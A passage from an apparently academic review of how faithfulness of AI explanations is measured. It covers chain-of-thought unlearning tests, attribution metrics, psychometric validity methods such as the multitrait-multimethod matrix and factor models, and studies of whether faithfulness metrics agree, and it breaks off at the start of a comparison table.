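Another reply to the sceptics is to change the model itself. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, point out that deleting a sentence from a chain of thought leaves the knowledge behind it in the model's weights, so the model may simply reconstruct what is missing. Their test tries to remove that knowledge:

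1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a chain of thought, and keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. Split the chain of thought into sentences and treat each one as a step.
3. Take a copy of the model and train it to make the content words of one step less likely, while keeping its predictions stable on four steps from other questions. This is called *unlearning*.
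4. Check that the step has become less probable, that the answers to 20 other questions have mostly stayed the same, and that general ability hasn't suffered.
5. Ask the changed copy for an answer without a chain of thought.

Tutek and colleagues count a chain of thought as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. They call this *parametric* faithfulness and say that corruption tests measure *contextual* faithfulness. Sun and colleagues have since studied whether training for one improves the other.

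Across 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, between 22 and 71 percent of chains of thought passed. The pass rate was higher than in the adding-a-mistake test in 12 of the combinations. For LLaMA-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it was 40 percent, compared with 16 percent in the adding-a-mistake test. But for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, which needs several facts per question, it was lower, at 22 percent compared with 50. The copies kept at least 94 percent of their answers to the other questions on average, and their accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark fell by at most 0.3 points.

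Tutek and colleagues treat the pass rate as a lower bound on faithfulness. An answer may survive because the unlearning failed, or because the model had another valid route to it. Step 1 also removes any question on which the model changes its answer when it reasons in writing, and these are the questions for which written reasoning matters most. The test can show only that knowledge stated in the text also supports the answer the model gives without writing anything.

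### Unlearning the wrong sentence

A lower bound is valid only if the answers changed because the model lost the knowledge in the step. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with two controls. In one, they unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length from elsewhere in the dataset, and in the other, the original step with its words shuffled. The table gives averages over the same four datasets.

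| Chains of thought with a changed answer (%) | Original step | Irrelevant step | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 67.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 |
| LLaMA 8B | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| LLaMA 70B | 22.8 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

In one case, a model picked eyeglasses as the best example of an object that refracts light. It changed its answer after unlearning the step about eyeglasses, but also after unlearning an irrelevant sentence about things that take decades to decompose. Unlearning irrelevant sentences produced about 60 percent as many changes as unlearning the real steps for the 8B model, and over 90 percent as many for the 70B model. On StrategyQA, unlearning irrelevant sentences changed 29.7 percent of the 70B model's answers, compared with 25.0 percent for the real steps.

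Effects this large can occur even though the controls mostly left more than 95 percent of answers to other questions unchanged, because a chain passes the test if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. If each step had a 5 percent chance of changing the answer by accident, a two-step chain would pass by accident about 10 percent of the time and a ten-step chain about 40 percent. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that both the original and the control scores rose with the number of steps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reduces this advantage of longer chains by scoring the proportion of steps that change the answer when unlearned.

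Mitsuhashi and colleagues correct the score by subtracting the control result, which leaves 14.2 points for the 8B model when irrelevant sentences are the control. That figure may be slightly too low. If accidental and genuine changes are independent, some answers would have changed for both reasons, and the estimate becomes $(36.3-22.1)/(100-22.1)$, or about 18 percent. Shuffled words are a less reliable control because the model may still infer the original sentence from them.

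The correction leaves only about 2 points for the 70B model, but this does not show that its chains of thought are almost all unfaithful. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more alternative routes to an answer. If so, we would learn little from erasing one route about whether a chain of thought is faithful.

Internal evidence can be more informative when researchers know what the model learned. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained language models to choose between products, such as washing machines, for fictional characters with randomly generated preferences. They asked the models how heavily they had weighed each attribute and compared their answers with the weights inferred from their choices. An early version of one model chose well but reported its weights inaccurately, while a later version did both well.

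From these two versions they built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. They then measured how much choosing and reporting relied on the same internal components. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The two groups' scores overlap, so the measure can't reliably classify a single model.

Atkinson and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the accuracy of a report and "grounding" for whether the process described in the report caused it. An accurate report could come from an unrelated mechanism, just as a student can memorise an answer without being able to work it out. This supports the sceptics' distinction, but it also limits their argument, because Atkinson and colleagues established accuracy by comparing outputs with outputs and needed the internal measurements only for grounding.

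### Random heatmaps

Some researchers are sceptical of attribution metrics because random importance scores sometimes do as well on them as real attribution methods. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, compared ten attribution methods with random scores on three image classifiers. On deletion curves and related metrics, the random scores looked comparable to the real methods and beat some of them.

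In a test on a photograph of a linnet, deleting the top 30 percent of pixels lowered the network's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by a recent method, by attention weights or at random. Later deletions could hardly lower it further, so all three explanations got a high average score. The network may have been reacting to the damage to the image rather than to the loss of the pixels it relied on.

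Their alternative, SaCo, avoids cumulative deletion. It sorts the pixels by importance into equal groups, usually ten, replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value, and compares every pair of groups. If $m_i$ is the total importance of group $i$, with group 1 the most important, then

$$\text{SaCo}=\frac{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\,(m_i-m_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(m_i-m_j)},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is 1 if replacing group $i$ lowers the confidence at least as much as replacing group $j$, and −1 otherwise. Random scores average about 0, and most of the real methods scored above that.

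SaCo correlates at only about 0.2 with the older metrics. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the older metrics fail to capture faithfulness, but a weak correlation can't show whether SaCo or the older metrics measure it. SaCo's ranking of methods can also change with the number of groups. With five groups, one method scored 0.46 and another 0.32, but with twenty, the first scored 0.23 and the second 0.36.

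Later work on images has found the same weakness in other metrics. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that one test, which checks whether deleting relevant pixels lowers the model's score, failed to distinguish random pixel selections from real attribution methods. But attribution metrics do not fail this way on all kinds of data. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), deleting inputs in order of importance damaged forecasts for 30 sales series far faster than deleting them at random. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found average rank correlations of 0.29 to 0.71 on tabular data, where random attributions would score about 0.

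Better-than-random scores don't necessarily reflect faithfulness, however. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a finding that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rise even when the predictions and explanations stay the same. Such a rise is a poor reason to trust an explanation more.

### Does the construct exist?

Faithfulness could still be a real property even if these tests measure something else. Parcalabescu and Frank call the search for a true metric an open problem, which assumes there is something to find. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" but treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

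The best evidence for the more radical doubt comes from networks small enough to search completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that not both are, and another checks whether only the first is true or only the second is.

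Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for a network by checking whether changing a neuron's state had the same effect as changing the matching step of the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and each matched several different sets of neurons. The researchers also found many parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. If faithfulness means matching the network's one reasoning process, it's unclear which of these explanations is faithful, even with full access to the network.

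Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. Researchers could look for stricter criteria that would leave a single explanation, or they could stop requiring that there be only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper treats the two doubts as separate faults. The first is that researchers measure a quantity other than the one they make claims about, and the second is that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. It recommends stating which questions an explanation should answer and judging the explanation by how well it answers them, which is close to Shanklin and colleagues' view.

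Several explanations can be equally good and still be better than others. For the applicant whose salary and deposits each made the income "too low", the question of which was the real reason may have no answer. But an explanation that cites the applicant's postcode is still wrong, because the model never received the postcode.

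## What each view predicts and which statistics could tell the views apart

On any of the four views, the explanation that cites the postcode is wrong. The views differ about explanations that are each partly right, and for those they predict different patterns in the scores. Four questions separate them:

- Do all the metrics correlate strongly once one corrects for noise?
- Do metrics correlate more when they share a property or when they share a procedure?
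- If a change to the explanations improves one score, do the other scores improve too?
- Do the metrics converge once people agree on what the explanation claims?

| | One property with error | Several properties | One requirement that each use completes | Something other than faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations after correcting for noise | Close to 1 for every pair | High within a property, lower between properties | High for metrics that test the same claim, possibly low for the rest | High for metrics that react to the same side effect |
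| What the metrics group by | Nothing, apart from errors that similar procedures share | Property | Claim | Procedure |
| Effect of improving one score | All scores improve | Scores for the same property improve | Scores for the same claim improve, and others may get worse | Scores from similar procedures improve, though the explanation may be no more faithful |
| Effect of fixing the claim | Little, because the metrics already agree | Little beyond the choice of a property | Metrics that test the claim converge | Metrics with different procedures still disagree |

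The error view does not require correlations of exactly 1, because correcting for noise leaves systematic errors in place. But on this view, the remaining disagreement between tests should shrink as the procedures improve. The sceptics' predictions are the least certain, because sceptics disagree about what the tests measure instead.

The view that there are several properties is hard to distinguish from the view that each use completes one requirement, because a property and a claim often coincide. Their predictions differ most clearly when two metrics share a property but use different baselines. For a refused loan, one metric might use an average applicant as the baseline and the other an applicant who barely qualified. Someone who believes in a single property called correctness should still expect the two scores to correlate well. Shanklin and colleagues can accept a low correlation,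 but they would have to decide before seeing the data whether the baseline is part of the claim or only a matter of measurement.

### Two properties, two baselines

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, start from the premise that a test score depends on both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. They cite a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated each other. The ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The children may have given high marks to the classmates they liked, so the correlation between the ratings alone doesn't show that courteous children are honest.

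Researchers can separate the two influences by measuring each of several traits with each of several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. In a hypothetical study of faithfulness metrics, they score the same explanations for correctness and for completeness, first with removed features set to zero and then with them set to the dataset mean.

| Invented correlations | Correctness, zero | Completeness, zero | Correctness, mean | Completeness, mean |
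|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, zero | – | | | |
| Completeness, zero | 0.60 | – | | |
| Correctness, mean | 0.35 | 0.25 | – | |
| Completeness, mean | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 | – |

(In a real table, the diagonal would hold each metric's reliability.)

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing. The 0.35 passes if there is enough data, though it is modest.
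2. That correlation should exceed the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method. It does, at 0.35 against 0.25.
3. It should also exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. It doesn't, at 0.35 against 0.60.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with each other whichever methods one uses. Two traits have only one correlation between them, so this criterion needs at least three.

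Failing the third criterion means that these metrics cluster by implementation. An explanation's correctness score with the zero baseline would account for 36 percent of the variance in its completeness score with the same baseline, but only 12 percent of the variance in its correctness score with the other baseline. A researcher who used only the zero baseline would see a correlation of 0.60 and might well report that correct explanations tend to be complete.

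Campbell and Fiske estimate method variance from the difference between 0.60 and 0.25. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends this subtraction to the whole table. If the influences on a score add up, 25 percent of the variance in the example is common to all four metrics, 10 percent (0.35 − 0.25) comes from the property and 35 percent (0.60 − 0.25) comes from the baseline. The remaining 30 percent is specific to each metric or is noise.

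If all four metrics had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for noise would give correlations of 0.50, 0.86 and 0.36, in the same order as before, so equal noise would not explain the failure. Unequal reliabilities could change the order, which is one reason Marsh and colleagues apply the criteria only after removing measurement error. But Campbell and Fiske warn that errors can also correlate within a method. For example, if a zero baseline produces bizarre images that disrupt the network's predictions, the disruption affects both scores that use that baseline.

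Even a value above 0.35 would not have been strong evidence for a shared property. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, from agreement between very similar procedures (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity). Two versions of a deletion test that differ only in the baseline are very similar, so agreement between them is mostly evidence of reliability. Agreement between a deletion test and a test of the model's internal states would be stronger evidence for a shared property.

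### When the method is part of the claim

Campbell and Fiske concede that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to know. For example, a tendency to agree with every statement can be a source of error in one questionnaire and the trait being measured in another. They illustrate this with old tests of social intelligence and mental alertness, each of which included tasks on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. When they treated the three social tasks as measures of social intelligence, the tasks correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31, too weakly to establish social intelligence as a separate ability. When they used the same data but treated the kind of task as the trait, the correlations between the two tests showed some validity for comprehension (0.48) and vocabulary (0.47).

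Marsh and colleagues analysed data from 18,047 students on constructs such as self-concept and achievement in five school subjects. They give constructs and subjects equal status, because it would be odd to dismiss the difference between mathematics and biology as a nuisance. The construct accounted for 28 percent of the variance and the subject for 24 percent.

One can relabel the invented table in the same way. If the baseline is the trait and the property is the method, 0.60 becomes the correlation that has to be high, and it easily passes the first three criteria. The table would then fit a sceptic's argument that the scores mostly reflect how the network reacts to zeros or to averages. It would also fit the view of Shanklin and colleagues in a setting where the baseline is part of what the explanation claims. The correlations are the same in both cases, so deciding between the two views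 requires other evidence, such as whether the scores can detect explanations already known to be false about that claim.

The table is easier to interpret when two methods of measuring the same trait don't correlate at all. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations. Both methods may be inadequate, which for faithfulness would fit the error view. One of them may measure something else, which would fit a limited scepticism. Or the trait may be "not a functional unity", which would fit the view that faithfulness is several properties.

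### Three factor models

Factor analysis asks whether a few unobserved variables, called *factors*, could have produced a table of correlations. The simplest model has one factor. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, write it as

$$X_i = \lambda_i\,\eta + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $X_i$ is the score on metric $i$, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, $\eta$ is the factor and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. The *loading* $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the metric depends on the factor. This is the error view in statistical form, with faithfulness as $\eta$.

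If the errors are independent and the factor also has a variance of 1, two metrics correlate at the product of their loadings. Metrics with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.40. For any four metrics, it follows that

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23},$$

because each product equals $\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$. In the invented example, the three products are 0.36, 0.12 and 0.06. No choice of loadings can make them equal, so a single factor can't have produced these correlations, unless they come from a sample too small to trust.

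The view that faithfulness is several properties corresponds to a model with several correlated factors. Each metric loads on one property, and the properties may correlate, as height and weight do. A correctness metric and a completeness metric are then related only through the two properties, so sharing a baseline shouldn't matter. This model fails too, because it would require 0.60 × 0.60 to equal 0.25 × 0.25.

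The third model gives every metric two loadings, one on a property and one on a procedure. It can reproduce the example without assuming any of the views. Large property factors would support the view that there are several properties. Almost perfectly correlated property factors, together with small procedure factors, would support the error view. Large procedure factors would support the sceptics, or Shanklin and colleagues if the procedures correspond to different claims.

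This model is hard to fit. It has eight loadings to estimate from the invented table's six correlations, even before counting any correlations between the factors. TIBCO's *Example 14*, from a software manual, describes a simpler version that replaces the procedure factors with correlated errors, but even that version needs at least two traits and three methods. Marsh and Bailey tried the full model on 255 tables built from real data and 180 from simulated data. It produced a usable solution, without impossible values, for 24 percent of the real tables and 22 percent of the simulated ones, compared with 99 and 96 percent for the version with correlated errors. The full model nearly always failed on small tables with small samples, and most tables of faithfulness metrics are likely to be small. Marsh and colleagues add that experts still don't agree on which version to use, and they recommend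 returning to Campbell and Fiske's criteria with the measurement error removed.

### Does faithfulness cause the scores?

A factor model can fit even when no factor exists. *Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) cites a demonstration in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test questions. A standard model of a single underlying ability fit the data perfectly.

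A construct can relate to its measures in two ways. A *reflective* construct causes its measures. Dominance, for example, makes people more likely to agree that they would make good military leaders and that they try to control others. A *formative* construct depends on its measures. Socioeconomic status is made up of factors such as income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status, but an increase in status doesn't produce the pay rise.

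Measures of a reflective construct should correlate because they have a common cause, but measures of a formative construct need not. For example, a poorly paid professor has a lot of education and little income, but this doesn't make either a bad measure of socioeconomic status. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, points out that leaving out a measure also affects the two kinds of construct differently. Dropping one question from a dominance questionnaire makes it less reliable, while dropping income from socioeconomic status may change what the term means.

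The error view requires faithfulness to be reflective, meaning that making an explanation more faithful tends to improve every score. People who believe in several properties can treat each one as reflective and overall faithfulness as formative, meaning that it is made up of those properties, as overall fitness combines strength and stamina. The score in Shanklin and colleagues' account is also formative, because a specification defines it by combining marks from chosen comparisons, but different ways of approximating that score should still converge. Sceptics think the scores may well have a common cause, but one other than faithfulness, such as how easily damaged inputs confuse the model.

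Low correlations between metrics are therefore a problem for a reflective construct but not for a formative one. A researcher whose metrics disagree could use this as an excuse to average them and call the result a formative index of faithfulness. To justify the index, the researcher would have to explain why it contains those metrics and not others, and why they have those weights.

Some common statistics can't distinguish the two kinds of construct. Principal component analysis, for instance, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. Borsboom (2006) notes that this makes it a formative model, since the components are calculated from the scores and can't have caused them. A first component that captured 70 percent of the variance in a set of faithfulness metrics would be a convenient summary, but it wouldn't be evidence of a common cause. *A Tetrad Test for Causal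 Indicators* (Bollen and Ting, 2000) offers a more direct test. Reflective and formative models often imply that different products of covariances are equal, much like the products of correlations above, and the test checks which of these equalities hold.

Experiments can go further. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove that if a single factor causes all the scores, anything that influences them only through that factor must change them in proportion to their loadings:

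$$\frac{E(X_i \mid T=1)-E(X_i \mid T=0)}{\lambda_i}=\frac{E(X_j \mid T=1)-E(X_j \mid T=0)}{\lambda_j},$$

where $T$ is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it. Suppose that two faithfulness metrics have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, and that a new explanation method raises the first score by 0.4 standard deviations. The second should rise by 0.2. If it doesn't move at all, a single common cause is ruled out, even if the one-factor model fitted the correlations perfectly. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied their test to a questionnaire on life satisfaction and later deaths, and found strong evidence that its questions do not all reflect one underlying satisfaction.

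This makes precise the question of whether improving one score improves the others. If the intervention is training on a metric, that metric can't be one of the two compared, because training can raise its score directly without making the explanations more faithful. A failed test counts against a single factor but doesn't show whether there are several factors or none.

### Correlations across images, methods and models

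The correlation between two metrics also depends on which items the researcher computes it across. In another invented example, two metrics score explanations from two methods on three images, and higher scores are better on both metrics.

| Score on metric 1 / metric 2 | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Method B | 6 / 8 | 7 / 7 | 8 / 6 | 7 / 7 |

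Both metrics give method B the better score on every image. Within either method, however, the correlation between the metrics across images is −1, because metric 1 gives its best score to image 3 and metric 2 to image 1. Pooling all six pairs of scores gives a correlation of 0.81. Without making an arithmetic mistake, one researcher could report that the metrics agree well and another that they are exact opposites.

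This is a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship in a whole population reverses within its subgroups. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that the paradox is more common than people think, and that it is most likely when someone uses data on one level to draw conclusions about another, such as using population data to draw conclusions about individuals.

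A correlation across methods shows whether two metrics rank methods similarly, and a correlation across images shows whether they give a method high scores on the same images. Neither correlation directly tests whether the possible explanations of one output have a single order of faithfulness. Testing that requires correlating the two metrics' scores across many explanations of the same output, then repeating this for other outputs.

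Correlations across images are especially easy to misread. If a network is 99 percent confident about one photograph and 40 percent confident about another, it has more confidence to lose on the first. Two deletion metrics will therefore both tend to score the first photograph higher, regardless of the explanations. The same can happen across models, since a fragile model loses confidence no matter which pixels are deleted.

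One study of ratings shows how levels can get mixed up. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) had 196 people, after exclusions, rate 30 explanations for seven qualities such as completeness, trust and fairness. One factor accounted for 40.5 percent of the variance, and three factors for 65.9 percent. The large factor could mean that some explanations were better in most respects. But the researchers also found that some people gave generally high ratings and others generally low ones, which could produce a large factor even if all the explanations were equally good.

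### Small samples and reversed scores

Comparisons of explanation methods have few data points because each method counts as only one. Suppose that two metrics correlate at 0.50 across the average scores of twelve methods. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.83, so the metrics could be unrelated or could agree closely. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.50 only about four times in ten. Scoring ten thousand images instead of a hundred makes each method's average more precise but doesn't add methods, and several of the twelve may be variants of one idea. Campbell and Fiske called the sampling error "appreciable" in a study with 124 people. In a sample of that size, an observed correlation of 0.35 has an interval from about 0.19 to 0.50.

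The choice of explanation methods also affects how strongly the metrics correlate. Campbell and Fiske point out that correlations fall when a sample covers only a narrow range of a trait. If researchers compare only the best methods, the metrics may seem to disagree, while adding a few random explanations that score badly on every metric can make them seem to agree. Both results are valid, but the first is more relevant to someone choosing between two good methods.

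Before calculating any statistics, researchers also have to reverse the sign of metrics such as infidelity and sufficiency, so that a higher score always means a more faithful explanation. Otherwise, metrics that agree will appear to conflict. For example, in a purely additive model, sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree on the ranking of every rationale, but their raw scores correlate at exactly −1.

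## Whether metrics for feature attributions agree with one another

For several years, studies of feature attributions reported that faithfulness metrics hardly agreed. In October 2026, a larger study found strong agreement among five such metrics. The studies correlated different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

### One small network

In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues trained a network to classify the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. They explained its outputs for 10,000 test images with four attribution methods: sensitivity analysis (the size of the gradient at each pixel), gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes the output score back through the layers) and a version of SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. As a control, they added an edge detector, which outlines objects without using the network.

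The researchers scored every explanation on three metrics. Two were deletion curves over 100 pixels, one starting with the most important pixels and the other with the least important. The third was faithfulness correlation with one pixel removed at a time. They replaced removed pixels with either the dataset's mean colour or a random one. For each attribution method, they then correlated the metrics across images using Spearman's coefficient, which compares ranks.

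| Scores compared (mean colour unless stated) | Sensitivity | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation and most-important-first curve | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness correlation and least-important-first curve | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| The two deletion curves | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
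| Most-important-first curve, random and mean colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Faithfulness correlation was only weakly related to either curve, and even a single curve changed noticeably when the replacement colour changed. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the metrics generally did not measure the same quantity. They added that results from one network show only that such inconsistency can happen.

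A positive correlation between the two deletion curves may not mean that they agree. When the least important pixels are removed first, a low score is better, and Tomsett and colleagues don't mention reversing it. If these are raw scores, the 0.77 for SHAP means that it tended to do badly on one curve for the images where it did well on the other. This may simply be because the network's confidence had further to fall on some images than on others. With raw scores, the negative correlations in the second row would indicate slight agreement.

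The average scores also conflict. When the most important pixels were painted over first, gradient times input scored best if the replacement was the mean colour, and SHAP scored best if it was random colours. When the least important pixels were painted over first, edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, SHAP came third and gradient times input came last. This is partly because edge-like explanations give low importance to large plain areas, and painting those areas the mean colour removes little information. Painting over an edge changes its contrast but leaves it visible.

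Random error can't explain this reversal. Rankings of the methods varied a lot from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random, never exceeded 0.48 and fell to 0.04 for faithfulness correlation. But averaging over 10,000 images removes nearly all of that noise. Even with an alpha of 0.04, the averages have a reliability above 0.99 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

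Fairly reliable metrics can also disagree. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arranged four photographs in a grid, two of them from the class to be explained, and measured how much of the importance fell on those two. On ImageNet photographs, alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, but the metrics usually ranked the methods differently. The B-cos method did well on precision, the share of positive importance that falls on the right photographs. It scored close to zero on specificity, which requires negative importance on the wrong photographs, because it assigns hardly any.

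### More methods and other data

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared nine attribution methods and three dummy methods: random scores, an edge detector and a fixed blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from CIFAR-10, averaged each method's scores over the photographs, and then correlated the metrics using Kendall's coefficient. This is the share of pairs of methods that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

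No pair of faithfulness metrics correlated significantly in all three combinations of network and dataset. The closest pair correlated at 0.82 and 0.73 for two networks on ImageNet. Both metrics in that pair correlate importance scores with the effects of removing pixels. By contrast, two complexity metrics, which measure how far an explanation concentrates its importance on a few pixels, correlated at 0.94 to 1.0. Both use only the importance scores, so neither the network nor the replacement colour can make them disagree.

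The lack of significance is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only 12 methods and 15 pairs of faithfulness metrics to test, the strongest pair needs a correlation of about 0.65 to be significant. Two metrics could rank 80 percent of method pairs in the same order and still miss that threshold.

Stassin and colleagues also correlated each faithfulness metric with itself under different replacement colours. The correlation stayed above 0.85 for a metric that removes whole patches, but sometimes fell below 0.2 for a pixel-by-pixel deletion curve. None of the faithfulness metrics they tested consistently ranked the three dummy methods last. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also found that the rankings of attribution methods produced by deletion and insertion curves depend heavily on what replaces the removed features.

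Agreement among metrics also depends on the attribution method. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 20 metrics gave a method more similar ranks than chance would. On images, they did so in a large majority of cases for three methods related to SHAP, but in only about 27 percent of cases for four others, where chance alone would give 10 percent. The 20 metrics also include measures of robustness and complexity. Some of the faithfulness metrics replaced pixels with black and others used the mean or random colours, so part of the disagreement may come from the different replacements.

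On tabular data, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found "little consensus". They used five datasets, including loan applications and spam emails, with a linear model and a small neural network for each. They combined three attribution methods with four reference points, such as the median of each feature, and added random explanations, which made 13 set-ups. For the linear models they also included the exact explanation. Three metrics then ranked the set-ups:

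- The prediction gap on important features adds noise to the top few.
- The ablation curve measures how much the model's performance suffers as one perturbs features in order of importance.
- Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the shapes of the others, and counts the most typical set as the best.

But the two perturbation metrics rank the same three set-ups highest, in the same order, on all five datasets that Barr and colleagues tested. The probability of this happening by chance on a single dataset is 1 in 1,716. The two metrics do diverge further down the rankings. All the disagreement in the top three comes from bottleneck distance. Barr and colleagues concede that this metric has no built-in criterion for a good explanation, so it would probably select a poor one if most of the candidates were poor.

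They also took exact explanations of a linear model and shuffled a growing share of them among the cases. Only the scores from the ablation curve got steadily worse, as a good metric's should. Those from the prediction gap did not, and on the spam data the set-up it ranked first changed twice as the number of perturbed features grew. The prediction gap may therefore be a poor metric even where its top three looks right.

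### Strong agreement on documents

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, applied 13 attribution methods to four models that process documents such as receipts, forms and letters. They used eight datasets, covering document classification, word labelling and question answering, and removed whole words or image patches rather than single pixels. They tried several replacement values and kept those that harmed the models' performance least, reasoning that any extra harm probably came from unnatural inputs.

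Saifullah and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by each metric for every dataset and model, then calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings. They ranked from best to worst, which avoids a mismatch between metrics where higher scores are better and those where lower scores are better.

| Metric | How it works | Correlation with the other metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve (AOPC) | Deletes features, most important first | Strong with the next four |
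| Area between curves (ABPC) | Compares that curve with the one for deleting the least important first | Strong within the first five |
| Sufficiency | Starts from an empty input and adds features, most important first | Strong within the first five |
| Faithfulness estimate | Correlates each feature's importance with the effect of removing it alone | Strong within the first five |
| Faithfulness correlation | Does the same for random sets of features | Strong within the first five |
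| Sensitivity-n | Uses random sets too, but takes the squared error instead of the correlation | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Correlates the size of each importance score with the squared change in output | Weak, and only with faithfulness estimate |
| Infidelity | Takes the squared error under random noise | None |
| Monotonicity | Adds features, least important first, and checks that the score keeps rising | None |

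The pattern was much the same on each of the three tasks. However, the first three metrics share most of their calculations. Adding the most important features first produces the same partial inputs as deleting the least important first, so this version of sufficiency is the second deletion curve in reverse. If $A_{\text{most}}$ and $A_{\text{least}}$ are the average drops in the score for the two orders of deletion, then

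$$\text{ABPC} = A_{\text{most}} - A_{\text{least}}.$$

A metric calculated from two others will often correlate with both. The agreement between the deletion curve and sufficiency is more informative, because they test the model on different inputs and because Tomsett and colleagues found that deleting the most important features first ranked methods in nearly the opposite way to deleting the least important first. The curves also agree with the two correlation metrics, even though the curves use only the order of the importance scores and the correlations use their sizes.

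Sensitivity-n and faithfulness correlation both remove random sets containing 20, 40 or 60 percent of the features and use the same replacement values. But sensitivity-n scores the result by squared error, which depends on the scale of the importance scores, whereas faithfulness correlation uses a correlation, which does not. The weaker agreement of sensitivity-n with the other metrics therefore probably reflects that scale rather than which features each method identifies as important.

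### The two metrics that correlate with nothing

Infidelity and monotonicity might measure a different property, or they might be too unreliable to measure anything. Statistical tests could distinguish few or none of the 13 methods on either metric. Monotonicity is 1 if the score rises at every step and 0 otherwise, and it was nearly always 0 because a single small dip makes it 0. Infidelity scores were almost identical for all methods except the two that use attention weights.

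A metric that barely separates the methods can't rank them reliably, so it wouldn't correlate with the other metrics even if it were meant to measure the same property. A metric would produce the same pattern if it measured a different property on which the methods happened to be alike. Correcting the correlation for noise doesn't help here, because it means dividing by a reliability that may be close to zero.

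Two further pieces of evidence point to a problem with the noise used to compute infidelity. First, Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, deliberately damaged explanations of tabular models and checked which metrics detected the damage. Infidelity, again computed with random noise, failed to detect when they shuffled the explanation's values. Second, sensitivity-n, a version of infidelity that removes sets of features instead of adding noise, does correlate with the other metrics. Saifullah and colleagues give a formula that places noise around an empty baseline, but they describe adding noise directly to the input. In either case, the test never removes some features while keeping the rest.

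### Why the studies conflict

| Study | Data | What the correlations or rankings compare | What the metrics perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
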